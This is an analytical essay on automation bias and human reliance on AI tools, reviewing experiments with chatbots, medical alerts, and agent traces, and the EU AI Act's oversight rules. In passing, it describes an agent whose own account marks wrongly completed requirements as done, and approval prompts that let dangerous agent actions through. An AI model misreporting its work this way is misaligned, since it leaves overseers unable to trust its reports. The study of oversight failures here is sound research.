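People who trusted AI more accepted more wrong answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking, or who scored higher on a short intelligence test, did better when the chatbot was wrong. The cost explanation can account for these findings, because trust makes an error seem less likely, enjoyment makes thinking less of a burden, and ability makes a check more likely to succeed.

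The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. These participants consulted the chatbot on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for those without the limit, and accepted its wrong answers about as often (72.3% against 74.6%). This is some evidence against the cost explanation, since we might expect people to rely on the chatbot more when they have less time to work out the answer themselves. It is not decisive, because typing a question to a chatbot also takes time.

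### What pay and feedback changed

In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and found out immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers. The cost explanation predicts that they would reject more wrong answers, since pay makes errors more costly and feedback shows them that the chatbot makes errors. Because the same people received both pay and feedback, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

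People with pay and feedback still accepted 57.7% of the wrong answers. This could be reasonable rather than biased, because a few puzzles give them little evidence about the chatbot. Suppose a participant initially believes the chatbot is 90% reliable and gives that belief as much weight as ten observed cases. After seeing it give three right answers and three wrong ones, she should still think it is 75% reliable. People with pay and feedback solved only 64.2% of puzzles alone, so she should still follow the chatbot unless she is fairly sure of her own solution.

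Pay and feedback also protected people less from wrong answers than the rejection rates suggest. When the chatbot was wrong, people who received pay and feedback solved 45.5% of the puzzles, 19 points fewer than without the chatbot. The control group solved 30.7%, 12 points fewer than without the chatbot (42.4%). People with pay and feedback did better at the puzzles in general, but wrong answers lowered their accuracy at least as much as the control group's. The comparison is rough because the figures for working alone come from only one puzzle per person.

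Shaw and Nave write that deferring to a statistically superior system can be optimal. However, Shaw told PsyPost that users often slip into cognitive surrender without realising it (Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*). If so, people are not weighing costs when they accept an answer. The experiments do not settle this, because they recorded people's answers and confidence but not whether they had considered checking.

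### Medical students and false alarms

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, she follows a wrong recommendation.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, studied automation bias in 120 Australian medical students within two years of graduating. Each student prescribed drugs for nine fictional patients in a simulated computer system. Every patient's list included one drug that was clearly dangerous for that patient. For some patients, the system flagged that drug. For others, it missed the dangerous drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one. For the rest, it gave no alerts. The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check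 them in a drug reference, which they could open directly from the alert.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous drug missed | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Safe drug left out | 7% | 5% | 64% |

The researchers also varied how complex the cases were. Simple cases had three drugs and six pieces of information in total, and complex ones had eight drugs and 17 pieces of information. If complex cases take more work to check, the cost explanation predicts more errors in them. With wrong alerts, students missed 79% of the dangerous drugs in simple cases and 75% in complex ones. They left out the safe drug in 69% of simple cases and 64% of complex ones. Interrupting them with another task made no clear difference either.

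This is a weak test of the cost explanation, because students without alerts also missed about the same share of dangerous drugs in simple cases (46%) as in complex ones (48%). The complex cases may not have been much harder. A false alarm may also take no longer to check in a complex case, since the student has to look up the same drug however long the list is. Lyell and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, in which people monitored an automated system less well when the task was more complex.

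The false alarms are harder to explain by cost. Students had a trustworthy reference one click away and clear instructions to use it, but still followed most false alarms. They had little to lose, since the patients were fictional and everyone was offered the same two movie tickets. Some may also have thought that leaving out a drug was the safer mistake. But the study measured only errors, so we don't know how many students opened the reference and misread it.

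### Looking without noticing

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what people looked at while using a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid offered a diagnosis. Participants could check most diagnoses by clicking to open two to four readings, each visible for ten seconds.

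In earlier experiments with this kind of task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed, and people who had never seen the aid fail were especially likely to skip some. That fits the cost explanation, because someone who has seen only correct diagnoses has less reason to check the next one. But a minority of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed.

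Manzey and colleagues conclude from their second experiment that people may follow bad advice because they check incompletely, because they see the contradictory information but discount it, or because they look at it without taking it in.

Discounting contradictory information is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time and a user's own reading of the instruments is right 80% of the time. If the two disagree, the odds are 0.95 × 0.2 to 0.05 × 0.8 in the aid's favour, which gives an 83% chance that the aid is right. If her reading is right 99% of the time, that chance falls to 16%, and she should overrule the aid. In the simulation, most faults had distinctive symptoms, so a participant who had opened all the readings should usually have trusted them over the aid.

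The clearest problem for the cost explanation is that some participants open the readings without noticing what is in them. If taking in the readings was not worth the effort, neither was opening them. An economist could reply that concentrating takes more effort than clicking, and that the participant hoped to spot anything obvious at a glance. That may be true of some people, but researchers would have to measure the effort of concentrating separately to show it. The participant may also believe that she has checked.

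Sometimes the contradictory information takes no effort to get. In a 2001 study that Manzey and colleagues discuss, Sarter and Schroeder tested pilots who had an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. When the aid was wrong, the pilots did worse than without one, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The effect was stronger when the aid recommended what to do as well as identifying where the ice was.

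Wrong advice can also slow down people who resist it. *Automated decision aids* describes an experiment in which participants looked for conflicts between aircraft in simulated air traffic control. Those who answered correctly despite wrong advice took longer than they did in similar cases without an aid. An aid that was right 95% of the time influenced their choices more than one that was right 75% of the time. Both results are compatible with sensible weighing of evidence, since overruling a better adviser should take more evidence.

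### Answers that sound right

Almost half of the chatbot users in F-Secure's survey don't check an answer if it sounds right. How well that works depends on how many of the errors sound wrong.

The bookkeeper's 90% tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 entries. Suppose half of the wrong entries look odd to her and none of the right ones do. Of the 950 entries that look fine, 50 are wrong, or 5.3%. A further check on one of them is worth about $8.40 and costs $10, so she should skip it. Now suppose the tool writes so smoothly that only ten of the wrong entries look odd. Of the 990 that look fine, 90 are wrong, or 9.1%, and a further check is worth about $14.50. If she believes that half of the errors look odd when only a tenth do, she will wrongly skip the check, even though she is weighing costs correctly.

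A chatbot's manner might also affect people in ways unrelated to accuracy. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six difficult factual questions. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw neutral answers, and the other saw the same answers with emojis, emotional words and an opening line that praised the question. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

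The friendly style did not clearly change whether people opened other sources. But when the chatbot was wrong, the friendly style roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it. Since the style did not alter the stakes, the effort of checking or the chatbot's accuracy, any effect on agreement would be hard to explain by cost. People may have taken friendliness as a sign of competence, but when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its warmth, and four of them counted it against the chatbot.

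The evidence for this effect is fragile, though, because it only just reached statistical significance and disappeared when the researchers combined right and wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth increased agreement with wrong answers, but the estimated effect for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance. The friendly style also did not significantly reduce accuracy when the chatbot was wrong.

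People's checking habits showed a clearer pattern. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened websites other than AI tools for all six questions and 63 never did, so almost three-quarters either always or never checked this way. Differences between the questions explained almost none of the variation. Someone following the checking rule would usually check some answers and skip others, although she might reasonably treat six similar questions alike.

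Trust explained part of the difference. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sources, and people were more likely to open non-AI websites when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. The cost explanation predicts both. But the stakes were too low to explain why so many people checked everything. A right answer earned 10 pence, equal to 29 seconds' pay at the study's rate. Visiting more of these websites was also not associated with greater accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had picked questions on which online sources conflict.

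### Good aids that people underuse

People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. This underreliance is hard to explain with either information costs or automation bias. Following a good tool saves effort, so information costs give people no reason to reject it, and automation bias should make them follow it too much.

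*Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested whether people use aids less efficiently as the aids improve. The 127 participants had to detect a signal with and without a diagnostic aid. The researchers varied the task's difficulty and the aid's reliability, and compared performance with the best possible use of the aid. Participants always fell short of that, and by the most when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when they had the most to gain from following the aid.

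A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time alone, makes errors independently of the aid, and sides with herself in a third of their disagreements. If the aid is right 75% of the time, she will be right 73% of the time, about two points less than if she had always followed it. If she sides with herself just as often when the aid is right 96% of the time, she will be right 87% of the time, a loss of nearly nine points. The study gives a similar explanation, that people do not increase their dependence on the aid enough as it improves or the task gets harder.

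Bartlett and McCarley's earlier experiment, reported in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's performance, but they note that people in other recent studies with such aids had fallen well short of the best possible results. The fact-checkers who gave the AI's estimates too little weight made a similar mistake.

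Researchers have debated underuse for years and call it algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people often avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is more accurate than the human alternative. Logg, Minson and Moore, by contrast, found in 2019 that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's, which they called algorithm appreciation. The two findings may be compatible, since people could favour an algorithm at first and turn against it once they see it fail.

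Some loss of trust after a failure is rational, and Manzey and colleagues found that failures of the automated aid they tested affected trust more than reliable performance did. But if a person knows that a tool is still more accurate than she is, one error is no reason to abandon it. Someone who does abandon a more accurate tool may overrate her own judgment, or she may mind the tool's mistakes more than her own.

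### Which explanation fits

The cost explanation has two versions. Both assume that people weigh costs, but the first also assumes they know roughly how reliable the tool is, while the second allows that they may be wrong about the tool or about themselves.

| Finding | Costs with accurate beliefs | Costs with mistaken beliefs | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reject more wrong answers when they get pay and feedback | Yes | Yes | Only if effort can reduce the bias |
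| They still accept most wrong puzzle answers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Students follow false alarms they could easily look up | Only if they care little about the result | Yes | Yes |
| Operators open the right readings but don't take them in | No | No, unless concentrating is costly | Yes |
| People agree more with a friendly chatbot | No | Only if friendliness seems a sign of accuracy | Yes |
| People underuse the most reliable aids | No | Yes | No |

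The second version fits more of the findings than either alternative, but partly because it is so flexible. Someone can suggest a belief that would make almost any choice sensible. Automation bias has a similar weakness if its defenders explain underuse by adding an opposite bias.

To test the second version properly, researchers would have to ask people how likely an answer is to be wrong before they decide whether to check it. This would distinguish people who skip a check because they put the risk at 1% when it is really 20% from people who correctly put it at 20% and still skip a quick check on an important answer. The second group may well exist, since some workers in Kolmogorov Law's survey had accepted an answer they suspected was wrong, although the survey did not establish how much was at stake.

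## Making checks cheaper and better aimed

A tool's designers can influence whether users check it. A check is worthwhile when (1 − r) × d × L is greater than c, where r is the tool's reliability, d is the detection rate, L is the loss from an error, and c is the cost of checking. Designers can seldom change L, but they can lower c, raise d, or show users which answers are less likely to be right. Changing only what users believe about r is easier but does not always help.

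### How to tell whether a design works

Researchers often judge a design by whether people accept fewer wrong answers, but people would also accept fewer if they ignored the tool altogether. Guo and colleagues therefore separate reliance loss, which comes from following the tool too often or too seldom, from discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Their calculation uses four average scores. R is the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information. R₀ is the score from always following the tool or always following oneself, whichever is better. B is the score the person actually gets. Rₘ is the best score anyone could get while following the tool exactly as often as she did. Then

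Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Suppose a person disagrees with a tool on 200 questions. The tool is right on 100 of them and she is right on the other 100, and someone who studied the questions closely could tell the two groups apart. The table compares her decisions with and without a notice that the tool makes mistakes.

| | No warning | Warning |
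|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, out of 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Wrong advice followed, out of 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Right decisions, out of 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Best possible at the same rate of reliance | 160 | 200 |
| Reliance loss | 40% | 0% |
| Discrimination loss | 40% | 80% |

The warned user follows wrong advice less often but also rejects right advice more often, so she makes 120 right decisions with or without the warning. She now follows the tool on half the questions, which is the ideal rate, but she is no better at choosing when to follow it.

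The warning might still be worthwhile if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If following wrong advice is a loss of 3 and rejecting right advice is a loss of 1, the warning reduces her total loss from 200 to 160.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to an experiment in which people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but correcting that would have gained them little. Most of their loss was discrimination loss, so help in spotting which answers were wrong would have been more useful to them than a warning that the AI could be wrong.

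### Explanations that a user can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. It compares two tasks in which an AI highlights part of a text. In the first, someone asks where Einstein was born, and the AI highlights a line in a trusted source that says he was born in Ulm. The user can verify the answer by reading that line. In the second, someone asks whether a film review is positive. The AI says yes and highlights praise for the special effects, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The user can see why the AI said yes, but she has to read the whole review to find out whether it was right.

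The line about Einstein lowers c. The highlighted praise does not change c or d and may only persuade the user that the answer is right. Advice that is easy to absorb but hard to check can make decisions worse by replacing the user's own research, as in the model by Chen and colleagues.

Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from published experiments and looked for cases where people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in all five tasks where the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. It happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were published.

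If checking is easy enough, even a poor tool can be useful. Suppose an AI sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but a user can always tell from its explanations whether it is right. If she is right 80% of the time on her own, she can accept the AI's right answers and do the rest herself, which makes her right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the time. She would need to check very quickly, though, because after nine checks in ten she would still have to do the task herself.

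Many tasks do not allow this. Nobody can verify a prediction that a defendant will reoffend until the outcome is known. Other answers can be verified in only one direction. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path that runs through a wall does not prove that there is none. To verify an AI's claim that one of three exits is the nearest, the user needs to see the shortest path to each.

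Even an explanation that exposes errors helps only if people look at it. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, with a recommendation from an automated aid. Everyone saw the aid's scores for each vehicle. Half also saw how the aid had adjusted the scores for hazards such as thunderstorms, so they could spot a hazard it had left out or miscounted.

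The extra detail made decisions faster and more accurate. People tend to reject too much good advice from an unreliable aid, and the detail removed this tendency when the aid was reliable on 65% of missions. But it did not stop people from accepting wrong advice when the aid was reliable on 90%. This fits the checking rule, under which people check better tools less often.

### Links to sources

The most common obstacle to checking in F-Secure's survey was having no reliable source to check against. A link largely removes that obstacle. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared links with explanations. In the study, 308 people each answered eight two-option questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta also answered every question, half of them correctly. Its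 answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both.

| | Answer alone | Explanation | Links | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Questions people got right | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

When answers came without explanations or links, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Adding links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

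People did best with links alone, but only because Theta was wrong so often. Explanations led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong, which helps when a tool is usually right. If the acceptance rates stayed the same, people would do better with explanations alone than with links alone for any tool that is right more than about 75% of the time. The rates would probably change with easier questions, but the best design in an experiment with so many errors may not be the best one for work.

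Most of the 308 participants (189) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. People who opened a link spent about twice as long on the question (2.11 minutes against 1.08), and nobody earned anything extra for a right answer.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. People who had links but ignored them were right 24.2% of the time. The difference may overstate the benefit of opening a source, because people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to click. Links in everyday products may help less, since more than half of the Google summaries that Oumi examined cited a source that did not support them.

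Users could spot some errors without clicking. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. The comparison is rough because it rests on three questions and the contradictions arose by chance. But a tool that flagged its own contradictions could help users catch more errors with almost no extra effort.

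Asking the same chatbot again appears to be a poor substitute for checking a source. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people each answered three questions with ChatGPT's help, then tried them again using follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. They gave the same answer both times in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

### Warnings, highlighted words and unstated answers

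*To Rely or Not to Rely* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three designs. The researchers recruited 400 people to answer two difficult LSAT questions and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers gave good and bad advice about equally often and randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions.

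One group saw the advice unchanged. A second saw it with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information", which changes what people believe about r for every answer alike. A third saw it with uncertain words highlighted, which should show where r is low. The highlighting was strong for words the model had given less than about a 37% chance and lighter for those between about 37% and 61%. But a word may get a low probability simply because there are several good ways to say the same thing.

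The fourth group got an argument for the answer but not the answer itself, so they had to work it out. This design makes the advice harder to use, while the others are meant to show that the advice may need checking.

These are the results for the LSAT questions when a participant's first answer differed from the advice:

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Unstated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
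| Right advice followed | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Wrong advice followed | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Ratio of the two | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

All three designs reduced overreliance in at least some conditions but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Highlighting and unstated answers made people less likely to follow wrong advice on the LSAT questions, and apparently less likely to follow right advice too. The exception was the disclaimer, which significantly raised the ratio on the LSAT questions but not on the jars.

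This success is surprising for a general warning, since Blanchard and colleagues found such warnings the least effective measure in their review. It may be due to chance, because Bo and colleagues tested the ratio 12 times (three designs across two tasks, with three definitions of reliance for the jars), and a result this strong would appear by chance in about one test in 25. The participants also could not follow the disclaimer, because the researchers had told them not to consult anything else, so at most it made them think harder.

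The ratio is an imperfect measure. In the example of the warned user, it rises from 80/60 = 1.33 to 60/40 = 1.5, although she makes no more right decisions. The disclaimer group did better than she did because they followed more right advice and less wrong advice.

But none of the designs significantly changed how many questions people got right. Across all groups, participants got 36.0% of the LSAT questions right alone and 46.1% after advice. They would have got 62.1% right if they had chosen the correct answer every time either they or the advice had it. Reliance can change without accuracy changing, partly because Bo and colleagues count switching from one wrong answer to another as overreliance. Guo and colleagues would not count that switch as a loss, because the person was wrong either way.

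Bo and colleagues also asked people how confident they were before and after the advice. On the LSAT questions, confidence rose more when people had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they had done so correctly. A user who looks further only when she feels unsure would therefore often stop when she should keep looking.

### Forced pauses and answering first

A tool's design can also make people think before they accept an answer. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and doctors use versions of it, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time.

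Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds, make their own choice first, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

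When the AI was wrong, forced thinking reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%, but it made no difference to accuracy across all meals. The figures imply that people chose the right ingredient slightly less often when the AI was right, about 67% of the time instead of 72%. They may have rejected some good advice along with the bad, as the warned user did.

In another experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, and some of them had to answer before they saw the AI's prediction. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the results and found that answering first brought people closer to relying on the AI as often as they should, but made them slightly worse at telling when to rely on it.

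Under the checking rule, a forced pause reduces the extra time each check takes but increases the total time spent. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds anyway loses no more time by using the wait to think, and someone who has already worked out her own answer can quickly compare it with the tool's. But the pause applies to every answer, including the right ones. For the bookkeeper, whose time is worth $60 an hour, a 30-second wait on each of 1,000 entries costs $500. With the 99% tool, the wait would have to prevent at least three of the ten errors, at $200 each, to be worthwhile. With a 99.9% tool, it could never be worthwhile, because the tool would make only one $200 error.

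People may also resist such designs. Participants who liked or trusted the system less did better when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its design by customer ratings might well choose one that lets more errors through. The benefits were also uneven. When the AI was wrong, forced thinking raised the share of completely right answers, including the best replacement, from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking and from 3% to 6% among the others, though the second increase could be due to chance. Both groups got better at choosing which ingredient to remove.

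### Showing where a tool is weak

Experienced photographers know that a camera's automatic exposure usually works but can go wrong in snow, so they override it there. Fok and Weld use this example to show how someone can do better than a tool without checking every result. The person needs to know which situations are difficult for the tool and recognise them when they arise.

A display that gives this information replaces the tool's average reliability with a separate r for each kind of case. The bookkeeper's tool, which is 95% reliable overall, made 40 of its 50 errors on 200 unusual entries. The table compares the benefit of aiming her checks at those entries with the benefit of reducing the cost of each check from $10 to $4.

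| Policy | Total cost over 1,000 entries |
|---|---|
| Accept everything | $10,000 |
| $4 checks on every entry | $6,000 |
| $10 checks on unusual entries only | $5,600 |
| $4 checks on unusual entries only | $4,400 |

Knowing where to look helps her as much as cutting the cost of a check from $10 to $3.60. Providing that information costs the developer very little if it already has test results for different kinds of entry. An organisation could go further and let the tool decide alone in cases where it performs well, as Agarwal and colleagues did in their fact-checking experiment.

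The evidence that people use this information well is encouraging but limited. Besides the study in which descriptions of a tool's weak spots helped people detect errors, Blanchard and colleagues cite one that changed a language model's explanations to match its internal confidence, which narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy. None of the studies they reviewed compared risky and safe subjects within the same experiment, so we don't know whether people check medical or legal answers more closely without a prompt, or how much a display would add.

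### Reviewing the work of an agent

An agent that browses the web or writes code may take dozens of steps to produce one answer. Many agents record their plans, actions and reasons in a trace, often with screenshots. In principle the user can check everything, but reading the trace may take her longer than doing the task herself.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review such traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser for the user.

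In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and supervised it. One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent did not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and several had doubts about what the agent was doing but chose not to investigate.

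The second study tested three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, and a short text described the result, with links to screenshots. A specification listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, such as that the family wanted no guest passes. Participants judged finished tasks, some of which the agent had got wrong.

| | Flowchart | Text with links | Specification |
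|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts on wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right verdicts on all answers | 57% | 63% | 77% |
| Average time | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. But participants' reasons help explain why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, so a summary of the plan may reassure users without helping them find the mistake. Participants still wanted to know what the agent had done, and they opened the full trace most often when they had the specification.

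For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant step in the trace. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Participants used it for four tasks and a version of the ordinary trace for another four, and half of the agent's answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
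| Right verdicts | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two verdicts out of 48. The published averages imply that people identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the two extra correct verdicts were on right answers that people no longer rejected. So the new interface seems to have reduced the time a successful check takes by about 15% without raising the detection rate. With so few people, even the time saving could be due to chance. The increase in confidence after a missed error is the only one of these differences whose 95% interval excludes zero, and only barely (0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations).

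If the increase in confidence is real, it could cancel out the benefit of the quicker check, because someone who feels surer after missing an error has less reason to look again and may check the agent's next answer less closely. The green ticks may be partly responsible for the increase. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete still got a tick. Users could easily mistake that tick for an independent check.

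The assumptions may be the more useful half of the list. An agent makes many small assumptions that would be tiresome to approve one by one, such as whether the family lives in Washington State, which affects the price at the aquarium. The user can often tell at a glance whether such an assumption is right, so checking it takes her almost no effort. Several participants also asked to see what the agent had searched for and not found, or which other sources it could have used. A trace of completed steps usually leaves that out, and one participant pointed out that he could check individual facts but not whether the search had been complete.

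## Requiring a person to approve each decision

The designs described so far let the user skip the check, but laws and products often require a person to approve a tool's decision before it takes effect. The approver is there to catch errors and add facts the tool lacks, and anyone the decision harms has somebody to hold responsible.

Requiring a person to approve each decision works only if the reviewer has enough time to look at each case, enough information to judge it, the skill to recognise an error and the authority to stop it. A benefits officer who has 30 seconds per case will approve nearly everything, and so will a new employee who needs her manager's consent to overrule the software. The requirement takes time and effort but may still catch almost no errors.

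### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Developers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

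The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions time for oversight, though a court might count that as support.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The standards bodies had published only one by then.

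Knowing about automation bias may not protect people from it. The medical students in the prescribing experiment knew the alerts were sometimes wrong, and still followed most of the false alarms. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on developers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A developer can explain the bias in a manual, but the employer decides how many cases an overseer must clear in an hour.

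For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each of them misses 20% of false matches, and they make their mistakes independently, only 4% get past both. But the same resemblance may fool both of them, or each may leave the work to the other, and then the share missed could be close to 20%. National or EU law can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

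### Ben Green's objection

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can get around the first kind of rule by adding an official who approves every machine decision. The other two kinds require more of the official, but Green argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies require.

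A reviewer can make results worse. Suppose a tool gets 950 of 1,000 decisions right, and a reviewer corrects 20 of its 50 errors. If she also wrongly overturns 3% of the correct decisions, she adds 28 or 29 errors, more than she corrected. Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often overrode a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant, and that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

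Green also objects that oversight rules make flawed tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided they exercised their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is only useful if it can change sentences, in which case it has to be good enough to justify the changes.

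Oversight can also shift the blame from a system to the people who use it. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A reviewer would have to be exceptionally good to make such a system safe. If she accepted all four right matches out of every 100 and caught 80% of the 96 wrong ones, she would still approve about 19 wrong matches, so more than four-fifths of the matches she approved would be false.

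Green wants an agency to justify in writing why a tool is suitable, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using the tool. He doesn't want governments to let algorithms decide without human oversight.

Agencies also have good reason to keep reviewers in the meantime. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. If an agency will use a tool anyway, a reviewer who catches a few of its worst mistakes may be better than none, as long as she does not overturn too many correct decisions. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions about defendants, where errors are harder for a reviewer to spot than in a citation or a line of code. His argument is strongest against agencies that count the reviewer as a safeguard without measuring how many errors she catches.

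### Approval prompts

Coding agents ask for approval far more often than most tools do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for approval.

People who approve 97% of commands may still be reading them. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objected only to danger would approve 99.9% of commands. The contrast with plans suggests that people engage more when asked about the whole task, but it is also weak evidence about safety, because a user may reject a plan just to ask for a different approach.

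Approval prompts often don't give people enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about how agents handle files and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). Prompts usually show a command but not its effects, so a user who approves a short command that runs a script may not know what the script does.

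Approvals also take time. One developer quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said they defeat the point of working faster because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 practitioners who answered the paper's survey questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is the kind of selective checking that follows from the checking rule.

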